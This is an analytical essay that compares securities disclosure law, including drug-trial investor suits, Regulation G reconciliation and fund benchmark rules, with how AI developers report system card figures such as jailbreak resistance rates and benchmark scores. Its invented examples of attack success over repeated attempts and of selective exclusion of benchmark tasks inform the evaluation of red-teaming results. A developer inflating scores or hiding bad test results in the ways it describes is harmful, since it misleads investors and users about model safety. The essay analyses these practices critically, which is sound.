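Investor suits over drug trials are the closest precedents for system card numbers because drug companies, like AI developers, test their own products, choose the measures, and announce results before outsiders have the data. In the cases below, appeals courts decided whether a lawsuit could go ahead. They assumed that the investors' factual allegations were true and asked whether those facts would amount to a violation, so they did not decide whether any company had committed fraud.

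**The Rigel case was a dispute over method.** In a 12-week trial, Rigel Pharmaceuticals tested an arthritis drug on 189 patients in the United States and Mexico. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of patients who had improved by at least 20% by the end of the trial. In December 2007 Rigel announced that 72% of patients on the highest dose had improved that much, compared with 38% on a placebo, and that the difference was statistically significant.

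Ten months later, Rigel presented the results by country, and they looked less impressive. Patients in Mexico improved more often than patients in the United States, even on the placebo. Patients in Mexico also made up 42 of the 47 patients on the highest dose, but only 22 of the 47 on the placebo. The gap in improvement rates between the highest dose and the placebo was about 22 percentage points within Mexico and 16 within the United States, where only five patients took that dose. Rigel had announced the combined gap of 34 points.

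A pension fund sued, arguing that Rigel should have analyzed each country separately and then combined the results, which would then have been statistically insignificant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal in *In re Rigel Pharmaceuticals* (2012). In his opinion, Judge Hug reasoned that the fund was only disagreeing with Rigel's choice of statistical method. Rigel had accurately reported its method's results, and the fund did not allege that Rigel had chosen or changed the method after seeing the data. Hug contrasted this with *United States v. Harkonen*, a criminal case in which the defendant had run new calculations on data he had already seen and announced the result without revealing when or how he got it.

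The fund also complained that Rigel's announcement left out side effects. The announcement had listed two patients with high blood pressure, and a later journal article added three milder cases. Hug pointed out that Rigel had labeled its table "key safety results", not all results, and had said it counted only cases of moderate severity or worse. He rejected the idea that a company must break down its totals by every category that might interest investors. So Rigel could lawfully announce the 34-point gap without the results for each country, even though neither country's results showed a gap that large.

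**Elan's favorable subgroup.** Elan and Wyeth tested an Alzheimer's drug, bapineuzumab, in about 240 patients. Their June 2008 press release was headlined "Encouraging Top-line Results", with a subheading saying that the results on the main measures were not statistically significant. The encouraging result was a benefit in patients without a particular gene variant, which the companies found in a post-hoc analysis (one devised after the planned analysis). When they presented the full results six weeks later, Elan's share price fell 42% in a day.

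The investor Gary Kleinman listed four facts that the June release had left out. Higher doses had not worked better. The companies had switched from a linear to a curved statistical model. Three patients taking the drug had died, and none taking the placebo had. In the subgroup that seemed to benefit, the 21 placebo patients had declined by 11 points on the main cognitive test, compared with 7 in a larger trial. That steeper decline could have made the drug look better than it was.

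The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, upheld the dismissal of this suit too. In *Kleinman v. Elan Corp., plc* (2013), Judge Hall accepted that literal truth is no defense, because a true statement can mislead "through [its] context and manner of presentation". But Elan had disclosed the failure on the main measures and had labeled the favorable analysis as post-hoc. Hall reasoned that readers who see that label know to give the result less weight. The release did not address whether larger doses worked better, so it contained no statement on that subject that the omitted fact could correct.

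The court's treatment of the deaths is less convincing. It relied on the companies' later statement that no death had been linked to the drug, but readers in June could not judge that for themselves. Hall is more convincing on the share price. A 42% fall may show that the new information was material, but it doesn't show that the earlier statement was misleading.

Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, reached a similar result over an earlier announcement about the same drug. Courthouse News quotes the court's explanation that the companies had mentioned interim results as one of three reasons for starting a larger trial but had not said how strong they were. The companies had also warned investors not to draw conclusions until the study was complete.

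Arena Pharmaceuticals was seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a weight-loss drug, lorcaserin. In March 2009, its chief executive told investors he was confident of approval, citing "all the animal studies" completed so far. Arena didn't mention a study suggesting that the drug caused cancer in rats. The FDA revealed the study in September 2010, and Arena's share price fell 40% that day.

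The trial judge dismissed the suit because Arena seemed to have an honest scientific disagreement with the FDA about what the rat results meant for humans. Simpson Thacher's *Ninth Circuit* (2016) recounts that the appeals court called it a "close case" but revived the suit. Arena could have said nothing about animal studies, or it could have described the dispute and explained why it expected to win. Once it cited the animal studies as a reason for confidence, it had to disclose the one that gave reason for doubt. Its good-faith explanation didn't help, because investors would have wanted to know that the FDA disagreed.

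The main difference between Elan and Arena is that Elan told investors the bad news. Elan's readers knew that the trial had missed its main goals and could discount the rest, while Arena's readers had no reason to suspect that any animal study had gone badly.

Investors also need detailed information about the results before they can sue. Investors in another drug company, Nektar Therapeutics, alleged that unusual data had inflated an interim trial result. According to Cooley's *In re Nektar Therapeutics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit, partly because they hadn't adequately explained what the trial would have shown without the unusual data, or why the difference would have mattered to investors. Outsiders can rarely work that out unless the company publishes the underlying results. Someone who suspects that excluding tasks had raised a developer's benchmark score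 would have the same difficulty.

The courts' tolerance in the drug cases is easier to defend because drug trials have other safeguards. Researchers normally set their main measures and methods before they see the data. Rigel and Elan both presented detailed results to specialists within a year, and the FDA reviews the evidence before a drug can go on sale. A system card may be the fullest account of a test that a developer ever publishes, so an omission from it is less likely to be discovered later.

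### A model that "resists 98% of attacks"

In this invented example, a developer sells shares to the public, and investors read its system card. The card states that the developer's new model "resists 98% of attacks". The number is accurate because 2% of attempts to make the model misbehave succeeded in the developer's test. Whether investors could sue over a system card is a separate question.

Attackers can usually try again, so 98% is not the near-complete protection that many readers will take it for. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 10 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. That probability passes one half at the 35th try and reaches about 87% at the 100th.

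Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Some scenarios are harder to attack than others. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, so the success rate is 2% after one try and still 2% after a hundred. In a less extreme case, a model is vulnerable in a tenth of scenarios, and each try in those has a 20% chance of success. The average for a single try is again 2%, but at least one of 10 tries succeeds in about 9% of scenarios. As long as repeated tries on the same scenario are independent of each other, differences in difficulty can only lower the 10-try figure, so it must lie between 2% and 18%.

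Other things can push it above 18%. An attacker who learns from each refusal will have a better chance on the tenth try than on the first. Attackers also share methods, so after one person succeeds on the 500th attempt, others may succeed on their first. But a developer that detects repeated attacks and suspends the account might stop most people well before their tenth try.

A court therefore could not treat the 18% as a fact the developer concealed, because any reader could calculate it and the calculation rests on a doubtful assumption. The investors' case would be much stronger if the developer had run the 10-try test and left out the result.

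The table applies the drug cases to this result and to other facts the developer might have left out. The answers are predictions, and a court could well disagree with some of them.

| Omitted fact (invented) | Would investors consider it important? | Would leaving it out mislead them? |
|---|---|---|
| In the developer's own test, 15% of attackers succeeded within 10 tries | Probably, if customers use the model to read email from strangers | Probably, unless the card says that 98% is a single-try figure |
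| An outside tester succeeded in 30% of attempts | Very likely | Probably, if the card cites "our testing" in general as proof of safety, as Arena cited its animal studies |
| The developer removed one type of attack after seeing the results | Likely | Very likely, since this resembles *Harkonen* |
| Counting attacks that partly succeeded would have lowered the 98% to 95% | Perhaps | Probably not, since *Rigel* treats this as a dispute over method |
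| The model resists 99% of attacks in English and 88% in other languages | Depends on the customers | Probably not, since *Rigel* allows combined totals |
| The test consisted of 50 attacks, one of which succeeded | Perhaps | Doubtful, since the court in *Kleinman* rejected a similar complaint about a small subgroup |

In the row about the 50 attacks, one attack succeeded, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the true attack success rate runs from under 0.1% to nearly 11%. Good statistical practice would be to print that range next to the 98%, but the drug cases suggest that a court probably wouldn't require it.

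The developer's protection would depend heavily on its wording. "In single attempts using our internal set of prompts, the model resisted 98% of attacks" gives readers the unit of measurement and the source of the prompts, much as Rigel specified in its table which side effects it counted. Adding "so customers can rely on it against determined attackers" would undo most of that protection if the developer knew about the 15%, because determined attackers try more than once.

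The law also gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly. A developer that never runs the 10-try test has no bad result to leave out, and investors would struggle to prove that it intended to deceive. A developer that runs the test, finds the 15% and publishes only the 98% takes on more legal risk, even though it tested more carefully.

### Two accurate numbers that readers can't compare

Even a perfectly enforced half-truth rule would not let readers rank two models, because courts judge whether one company's statement is misleading in context without asking whether a competitor measured the same thing. In *Rigel*, Judge Hug approved an earlier decision holding that companies may report results from imperfect studies and need not disclose other ways of interpreting the data.

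Suppose, again with invented figures, that one developer reports that its model resists 98% of single attempts, and another reports that its model resists attack in 91% of scenarios when the attacker gets 10 tries. Both label their numbers clearly, so neither is misleading. If repeated tries on the same scenario are independent, the first model would resist 10 tries in 82% to 98% of scenarios. The second model's 91% falls inside that range, so a buyer can't tell which model is harder to attack, even if both developers used the same scenarios. Rule 10b-5 doesn't require them to agree on the scenarios, the number of tries or what counts as a success. It also doesn't require a third developer to publish an attack success rate.

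## How does reconciliation work, and could a benchmark score be reconciled?

Companies that report to the SEC may publish almost any adjusted profit figure, as long as they also show the standard figure and the steps that connect the two. Readers then have at least one number that every company calculates by broadly the same rules, which the ban on half-truths doesn't require. A similar rule for system cards would need a standard score to start from, and most AI tests don't have one.

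### How "pro forma" earnings led to Regulation G

During the 1990s, more and more US companies headlined "pro forma" earnings, meaning profit without certain costs. No rule defined the term, so each company decided which costs to leave out. Leaving out a cost can be honest and useful. If a company closes a factory once in twenty years, its profit without the closure costs is probably a better guide to next year's profit. But the same technique can hide costs that return every year.

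In December 2001 the SEC warned companies that anti-fraud law applied to these figures too, according to Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC's Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics*. A month later the SEC brought a case against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, whose earnings release had excluded a one-time charge of about $81 million but included, without saying so, a one-time gain of about $17 million. The gain let the company beat analysts' forecasts that it would otherwise have missed. *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008) reports that the share price fell roughly 10% on the day the SEC acted, after adjusting for the wider market.

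After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Section 401(b) required the SEC to write rules for non-GAAP measures. The SEC issued them in *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003), and they took effect that March. Regulation G applies whenever a company that reports to the SEC makes such a measure public, even in a speech. After a speech, the company can put the accompanying figures the rule requires on its website. Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's general instructions for filings, is stricter and applies to filed documents such as annual reports. The SEC extended part of it to earnings releases.

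### What a company has to show

This is a reconciliation for an invented company, ignoring tax:

| Item | $ millions |
|---|---|
| Net income under GAAP | 40 |
| Add back the cost of closing a factory | +25 |
| Add back shares given to staff as pay | +15 |
| Take out the gain from selling a building | −10 |
| Adjusted net income | 70 |

Regulation G requires the company to show the most directly comparable GAAP figure (here, the $40 million) and the steps from one figure to the other. Item 10(e) requires the GAAP figure to be at least as prominent as the adjusted one. The company must also say why it thinks the adjusted figure is useful to investors and, if it matters, what else management uses it for. The SEC asked for explanations specific to the company and its business, not boilerplate. For a forecast, the company needs to supply only the numbers it can get without unreasonable effort.

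The SEC's staff reads "prominence" broadly. A company can break the rule by putting the adjusted figure in a headline without the GAAP figure, by charting only the adjusted one, or by calling it "record performance" without describing the GAAP result as prominently. It can also break the rule by starting a reconciliation from the adjusted figure and working back to the GAAP one.

Item 10(e) also bans companies from giving an adjusted figure a name that readers could confuse with a GAAP figure. A company also can't describe a cost as non-recurring if it had a similar one in the past two years or is reasonably likely to have another within the next two. In 2010 the staff decided that this second ban covers only the description, so a company may still exclude the cost if it doesn't call the cost non-recurring, infrequent or unusual.

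Reconciliation costs companies little. The SEC estimated that each one would take half an hour of work by a junior accountant earning $26 an hour. It put the total at about $1.1 million a year for 14,000 companies producing six each. The estimate is low because a company has normally calculated the GAAP figure already. But a developer that has run a benchmark only in its own way would have to run it again.

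### Adjustments that disclosure doesn't excuse

A company can show every step of a reconciliation and still mislead. *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of answers from SEC staff last updated in December 2022, explains which adjustments the staff may object to. The answers aren't binding rules, but companies pay attention to them because the staff reviews their filings. Most of the answers have a plausible equivalent in AI testing.

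| Problem | Accounting example | Benchmark equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding normal costs | Leaving out an expense that the business regularly needs to operate | Leaving out tasks on which the model ran out of time |
| One-sided exclusions | Removing one-off costs but not one-off gains | Removing faulty tasks that the model failed but not faulty tasks that it passed |
| Changes between periods | Excluding a cost this year but not last year, without explanation | Giving a new model more attempts than the old one had |
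| Individually tailored accounting | Counting a year's subscription as revenue on the day the bill goes out | Giving partial credit where the benchmark's own rule gives none |
| Misleading labels | Calling a figure "gross profit" when the company calculates it differently from the GAAP line | Using a benchmark's name for an easier version |

One-sided exclusions are easy to make by accident, because developers have more reason to investigate a failure than a success. Suppose a model passes 140 of a benchmark's 200 tasks (70%), and the answer key is wrong for 15% of the passed tasks and 15% of the failed ones. A developer that checks only the failures will remove nine faulty tasks, which raises the score to 140 out of 191, or 73.3%. If it also checked the passes, it would remove another 21 tasks, and the score would be 119 out of 170, or 70%.

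A reconciliation would not reveal this, because it would show a line reading "nine faulty tasks removed, +3.3 points", which looks reasonable. The staff's answer on one-sided exclusions therefore adds to the duty to show the steps. The staff also considers some adjusted figures so misleading that even extensive, detailed disclosure can't correct them.

### OpenAI's two revenue figures

In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $70 billion. In October, the reported figure was $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traces the difference to how sales through partners such as cloud providers are counted. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense.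 OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

Suppose the provider's cut of a $100 sale is $20. Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and an expense of $20, while OpenAI's gives revenue of $80. The company has $80 left to cover its other costs either way, but its revenue is 25% higher under Anthropic's method.

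One line would have reconciled OpenAI's figures by adding the partners' share of about $20 billion to the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI records, for a total of $70 billion. Without that line, anyone comparing the September and October reports would see a 29% fall. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, described the new figure as a drop from what OpenAI had signaled. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AI stocks fell on the news.

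If a company subject to Regulation G had published the $70 billion figure, the SEC's staff might have objected even if the company had included a reconciliation. The staff lists counting revenue in full, where GAAP requires counting only the company's share, as an example of tailored accounting that may mislead. That seems harsh here, since the adjustment was meant to make two companies comparable. Both companies' methods comply with GAAP, because the right treatment depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. So even a detailed, legally binding standard can leave two companies' headline figures $20 billion apart.

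### Rules outside the United States

The International Accounting Standards Board, whose standards companies in the European Union and many other countries use, has gone further than the SEC by bringing adjusted profit figures within the annual audit. Its standard IFRS 18 applies to financial years that begin in 2027 or later. If a company uses its own profit measure in public statements to convey management's view of its performance, it must include the measure in a note to its financial statements. The note must explain how the company calculates the measure and why it is useful, and reconcile it with the closest standard figure. In the US, by contrast, Item 10(e) bans non-GAAP measures from the financial statements and their notes.

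IFRS 18 also defines "operating profit", which companies using international standards had calculated in different ways. The board faced a gap like the one in AI testing, and it created the standard figure and the duty to reconcile to it in the same document.

The European Union's markets regulator has had guidelines on "alternative performance measures" since 2016. They resemble the SEC's rules in that companies should define each measure, label it clearly, reconcile it, explain its use and not give it more prominence than the standard figures. The guidelines also cover measures of debt and cash flow, which IFRS 18 mostly leaves out. A company that stops publishing a measure should explain why. A similar rule for system cards would cover a developer that quietly drops a jailbreak test after a bad result, which the half-truth rule may not do.

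### Whether the US rules changed what companies report

Kolev and colleagues studied about 105,000 quarterly results from 7,904 US companies between 1998 and 2004. They took mid-2001 as the point when pressure from the SEC began, and tested whether the costs companies excluded from adjusted earnings were one-offs. If they were, the amount excluded in one quarter should not predict operating expenses over the next four. Each dollar excluded was associated with 55 cents of expenses over the following four quarters before mid-2001, and 24 cents afterwards.

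Some companies stopped reporting adjusted earnings altogether. In a small sample of 28 of these, the earlier exclusions had been worse than average, which suggests that the new scrutiny eliminated some of the most misleading figures.

But the study also found that costs companies labeled "special items" became less likely to be true one-offs after the SEC stepped in. Kolev and colleagues think that managers moved ordinary expenses into this category, for example by treating normal severance pay as part of a restructuring. A reconciliation shows that a company excluded $5 million of restructuring costs, but not whether the restructuring was real. Auditors may not insist on a correction, because moving a cost from one line to another leaves the final profit unchanged.

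The improvement from 55 to 24 cents is large, but it can't all be attributed to Regulation G. The later period starts almost two years before the rule took effect, and it includes Enron's collapse and the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The study also had no comparison group, and it used analysts' records of adjusted earnings instead of the companies' press releases.

Heflin and Hsu (2008), in *The impact of the SEC's regulation of non-GAAP disclosures*, found more modest changes. Companies excluded costs slightly less often and in smaller amounts, and their adjusted earnings met or beat forecasts a little less often. Companies also became less willing to use adjusted earnings to show investors their lasting profitability, the best reason for publishing such figures. After the drop in use, adjusted figures became more common than ever, according to Black and Christensen in *Policy implications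 of research on non-GAAP reporting*. They argue that the staff's answers may now restrict companies too much, and they favor slightly looser enforcement.

The rules probably made adjusted figures somewhat less misleading, but reduced their use only temporarily. The finding about special items is the most useful for system cards. A developer that had to reconcile its scores would have a reason to shift gains from steps readers can judge, such as extra attempts, to steps they can't, such as "removed faulty tasks". A good rule would have to be strictest about the steps readers can't judge.

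### A reconciliation for a benchmark score

In this hypothetical example, a benchmark has 300 tasks. Its standard run uses fixed prompts and basic tools, and gives the model one attempt at each task. A developer adds its own tools, gives the model three attempts at each task, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The developer reports a score of 82%.

| | One attempt | Best of three attempts |
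|---|---|---|
| Standard tools | 70% | 75% |
| Developer's tools | 74% | 82% |

The two changes together add 12 points, but how many of those points come from the tools depends on which change the developer makes first. If it adds its tools first, they account for 4 points and the extra attempts for 8. If it adds the extra attempts first, they account for 5 points and the tools for 7. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but a developer that wanted to advertise its tools would choose the second.

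Accounting reconciliations don't have this problem, because they consist of amounts of money that simply add up. Closing the factory cost $25 million wherever the line appears in the table. (Accountants do meet it elsewhere. When a company sells 20% more units at a 10% higher price, part of the growth in revenue belongs to both causes.)

The gains interact because extra attempts help most on tasks that a model solves only some of the time, and better tools can increase the number of such tasks. For example, the invented scores could arise if, with standard tools, the model always solves 190 tasks, solves 40 half the time and never solves the other 70. With one attempt, it solves an average of 190 + 20 = 210 tasks, or 70%. With three attempts, it has a 7/8 chance of solving each uncertain task at least once, so the average rises to 190 + 35 = 225, or 75%.

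Now suppose the developer's tools give the model an even chance on 24 of the 70 tasks it could never solve without them. The same tools are then worth 12 more tasks, or 4 points, on a single attempt, and 21 more tasks, or 7 points, with three attempts.

Interactions can also go the other way, when two changes fix the same failures. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme case. A developer could say that a larger reasoning budget added about 45 points if it put that step before the switch from ARC Prize's standard setup to the alternative one, or about three points if it put the step afterward, because scores in the alternative setup were already close to 100%.

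One solution is to average over every possible order, which would credit the tools with 5.5 points and the attempts with 6.5. That is fair in a mathematical sense, but neither number matches anything that happened in a test. A better reporting rule would leave the shared part unassigned:

1. Give the score from the standard run first, at least as prominently as the headline score.
2. Give the score with each change made on its own.
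3. Show the rest of the difference on a separate line, without dividing it between the changes.
4. List any tasks left out, and apply the same test for faults to passes and failures.
5. State the number of tasks and runs, with a margin of error for each line.

The invented developer's table would then look like this:

| Step | Score or change |
|---|---|
| Standard run | 70% |
| Developer's tools alone | +4 |
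| Best of three attempts alone | +5 |
| Extra gain from combining them | +3 |
| Headline score | 82% |

The margin of error matters because a benchmark score, unlike the cost of closing a factory, changes from run to run. In the 300-task example, if the developer ran each of the four conditions once and separately, chance alone could move the 3-point combined gain by about 4 points in either direction. A single set of runs therefore couldn't show that the changes interact.

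Cost is a more serious obstacle for AI developers than for companies reconciling financial measures. The rule above requires seven runs (the standard run, the full version, and each of the five changes alone), while testing every combination would take 32. Developers can avoid some runs by reusing results. Three attempts at every task with the developer's tools yield both the 74% and the 82%, and another three with standard tools yield the 70% and the 75%. When an AI agent works for hours on each task, a developer might reasonably run the full comparison on a random sample of tasks and disclose that it did so.

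Even with a complete reconciliation, a reader has to decide which score is relevant. The 82% counts a task as solved if any attempt was right, which suits a programmer who can test three versions of some code and keep the one that works. The 74% is the relevant score for a patient who gets three different answers to a medical question, because the patient can't test which one is right.

### Reconciling without GAAP

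The main objection to reconciling benchmark scores is that AI has no equivalent of GAAP to supply the standard figure. Benchmarks come from hundreds of organizations, and many safety tests are private.

One reply is that each benchmark needs only a named standard run, not a full equivalent of GAAP. The organization that maintains the benchmark could define this run by fixing the task version, prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and scoring rule. ARC Prize's standard setup is already close to this.

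Securities regulators already rely on a private body in this way. Real estate companies often report "funds from operations", a measure defined by their trade association, Nareit. The SEC's staff accepts that definition as it stood in May 2016. A company may use its own version if it follows the usual rules for adjusted figures.

A standard run also doesn't have to be the best measure of a model. OpenAI's complaint that ARC Prize's standard setup understates what its product can do may well be right, and companies make similar complaints about GAAP. Kolev and colleagues found that adjusted earnings tracked future operating income slightly better than GAAP earnings did (a correlation of 0.78 against 0.75). GAAP earnings are still a useful starting point because companies can't redefine them after a bad quarter.

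This reply has several problems. Developers would tune their models to the standard run, and whoever defines it could favor one company's way of building models. A maintainer may also depend on developers for funding or early access. The most serious problem is that a private safety test has no outside maintainer to define a standard run.

For private tests, the SEC's guidance on key performance indicators, the numbers that management uses to run the business, fits better than Regulation G. Regulation G excludes operating and statistical measures, such as the number of subscribers, because GAAP has no comparable figure. If it applied to AI developers, it would exclude nearly everything in a system card for the same reason. The SEC addressed such operating and statistical measures in its January 2020 *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition*. Its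 examples of key performance indicators include daily active users, sales per square foot and the number of data breaches.

The SEC generally expects a company that publishes such a number to define it, explain how it is calculated, and say why it is useful to investors and how management uses it. The company should also consider whether readers need to know about any underlying estimates or assumptions. If it changes its method, it should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affects current and earlier figures. A significant change may require the company to restate the earlier figures.

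Restating matters most when a developer improves its grading. Suppose a developer reports an attack success rate of 6.0% for its old model, then corrects its automatic grader, which had been counting some harmless answers as successful attacks, and measures its new model at 4.0%. Readers will conclude that attacks succeed a third less often. But if the corrected grader gives the old model 4.5%, then 1.5 points of the 2-point drop came from the grader. The developer can check this with little work by regrading the old model's saved answers. If it has changed the attacks, it has to run the old model again, which is harder once the model is retired.

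How management uses a metric would be particularly revealing in a system card. The SEC says that published metrics shouldn't differ materially from those that management relies on. Under that standard, a developer that based its release decision on a model's success rate after 15 attempts would have difficulty justifying a card that gave only the rate for one attempt.

Like the half-truth rule, this approach leaves each developer free to define its own test, so readers still couldn't compare attack success rates from two developers. A standard run would fix that. The wording is also soft, since most of it covers what companies should "consider". It is probably sensible to use standard runs for public benchmarks, and definitions and restated figures for private safety tests.

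### Perplexity as a common measure

In November 2026, a proposal from OpenAI raised the possibility of a more general standard. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own figures. About a week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

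Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training for most models, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

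Perplexity is attractive as a standard because it avoids most of the choices that make benchmark scores hard to compare. It involves no tools, repeated attempts or grading, and developers already calculate it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one of several tracking measures.

Some choices remain, and the most important is which text to test the models on. OpenAI's curve shows how well its models predict computer code kept out of their training (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Anthropic published its own curve in December using its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Although both developers published the same kind of measure, readers can't tell from it whose model predicts text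 better.

The way a model divides text into tokens also affects its perplexity. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each needing 500 bits to encode it. One splits the passage into 250 tokens, so it has 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into 200 tokens, so it has 2.5 bits per token and a perplexity of about 5.7. The second model looks worse only because it uses fewer tokens. Reporting bits per byte removes this problem, since both models score 0.5. An outside body could deal with the choice of text by testing every developer's model on the same unpublished passages.

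A harder problem is that perplexity reflects only part of a model's training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki, that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In that later stage, a model learns from feedback to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so ranking those two by perplexity would put them in the wrong order.

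Kaplan's other objections concern perplexity as a basis for limits. A developer could avoid a limit, with almost no downside, by changing its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Limits on pretraining might also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. A developer advertising a model in a system card would usually want the model to look strong. If the same number also triggered a limit, the developer would have a reason to make the model look weak, so a common measure is more reliable when it has no other use.

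Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He would track it alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Perplexity would be a useful addition to a system card if every developer measured it on the same text. It can't play the role that GAAP plays in reconciliation, because no list of adjustments converts a model's perplexity into its benchmark score. It is even less helpful for safety numbers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so a perplexity figure for the underlying model would be identical for both, even if they respond very differently to a request for help with a weapon.

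## Who chooses the baseline a result is compared with?

A reconciliation connects an adjusted figure to a standard one, but readers also need a baseline to judge whether either figure is good. Whoever publishes the figure usually picks the baseline, but investment funds have less freedom. A fund that earned 9% last year did well if the stock market earned 5% and badly if it earned 15%, so US rules prescribe part of the comparison.

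### What the investment rules prescribe

A mutual fund that advertises its past returns has to give its average annual return over one, five and ten years, or since its launch if it is younger. The return is the *T* that solves *P*(1 + *T*)^*n* = *E*, where *P* is a hypothetical investment of $1,000, *n* is the number of years and *E* is what the investor could withdraw at the end. The calculation assumes that the investor paid the fund's highest sales charge. Suppose a fund charges 5% to join and its holdings gain 10% in a year. Only $950 of the $1,000 is invested, which grows to $1,045, so the fund has to give 4.5% as its one-year return.

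The fixed periods prevent a fund from measuring its returns from the bottom of a crash. Its prospectus must also show those returns next to the returns of a broad market index, which tracks the prices of a large set of shares or bonds. This is a sensible baseline because investors can buy the whole market cheaply through an index fund, without paying anyone to pick shares.

Investment advisers, who manage money for clients and private funds, have had to follow the SEC's marketing rule since November 2022. An adviser that advertises gross returns (before its fees) must show net returns (after fees) at least as prominently. Staff answers in the SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026) add that both figures must cover the same period and use the same method. The staff were concerned about private funds that buy an asset with borrowed money and collect cash from their investors later. If a $100 asset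 grows to $130 over three years, the return is about 9% a year. If investors paid in only for the last two years, their return is about 14% a year, ignoring fees and interest. An adviser that calculated gross returns from the purchase date and net returns from a year later could hide the effect of its fees.

The rule also covers extracted performance, meaning the results of some of a portfolio's investments. According to the software company Ontra's *New FAQs significantly impact SEC Marketing Rule compliance*, the staff said in January 2023 that an adviser showing an extract's gross return must also show its net return, but has since withdrawn that answer. Since March 2025 the staff has accepted an extract's gross return without its net return if the adviser labels it as gross and shows the whole portfolio's gross and net returns at least as prominently, over a period that includes the extract's.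 A developer following the same principle could advertise its model's score on the chemistry questions in a science test, as long as the score on the whole test was just as easy to see.

In January 2026, SEC staff addressed how advisers may calculate net returns when new clients will pay higher fees than past clients did. Some advisers had read a footnote in the SEC's explanation of the rule as requiring them to use the higher fee. The staff now says the old fee may be acceptable, depending on the circumstances and the adviser's disclosures. The AI equivalent would be a score that a model achieved with a larger computing budget than most customers will get.

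Hypothetical performance is a return that nobody earned, such as the result of testing a strategy on past prices. Advisers may advertise it only if they have policies to make sure the figure suits the intended audience, and if they explain the assumptions and risks. One of the first penalties under the rule was for misleading hypothetical performance at Titan Global Capital, according to the compliance company SmartRIA. Titan had advertised an "annualized" return of as much as 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy by assuming that returns from the first three weeks would continue for a year. A three-week gain of about 21%, compounded over a year, would produce that number.

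### How funds choose easy baselines anyway

A fund can satisfy the index rule and still pick an index that is easy to beat. Advisor Perspectives' *How Mutual Funds Mislead Investors* (2021) compares four indexes of small US companies from January 1994 to June 2021. The Russell 2000 returned 9.76% a year, and the other three returned between 11.2% and 11.7%. Over that period, $1,000 would have grown to about $13,000 at the lowest rate and $21,000 at the highest. A fund that earned 10.5% a year could truthfully say it beat a small-company index if it chose the Russell 2000, but not if it chose any of the other three.

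Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost one-third of actively managed, diversified US stock funds named a benchmark index that didn't match their investments in company size or in the split between "value" shares (cheap relative to profits or assets) and "growth" shares. For example, a fund that buys small companies might compare itself with an index of large ones. Investors put more money into funds that beat their named index, even when it was a poor match and after Sensoy accounted for measures that fit each fund's style better.

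Funds can also change the index later. Mullally and Rossi (2025), in *Moving the Goalposts?*, collected the indexes that funds named in their prospectuses. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their index at least once between 2006 and 2018, and those funds averaged 2.27 changes. After a change, a fund may compare its old returns with the new index, and it has to mention the previous index for only one year.

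The indexes that funds added had lower past returns than the ones they already used, by 0.83% over one year, 2.39% over five and 4.81% over ten. Suppose a fund gained 80% in ten years while its index gained 83%. If it switches to an index that gained 78%, its record changes from three points behind to two points ahead, with no change in its investments.

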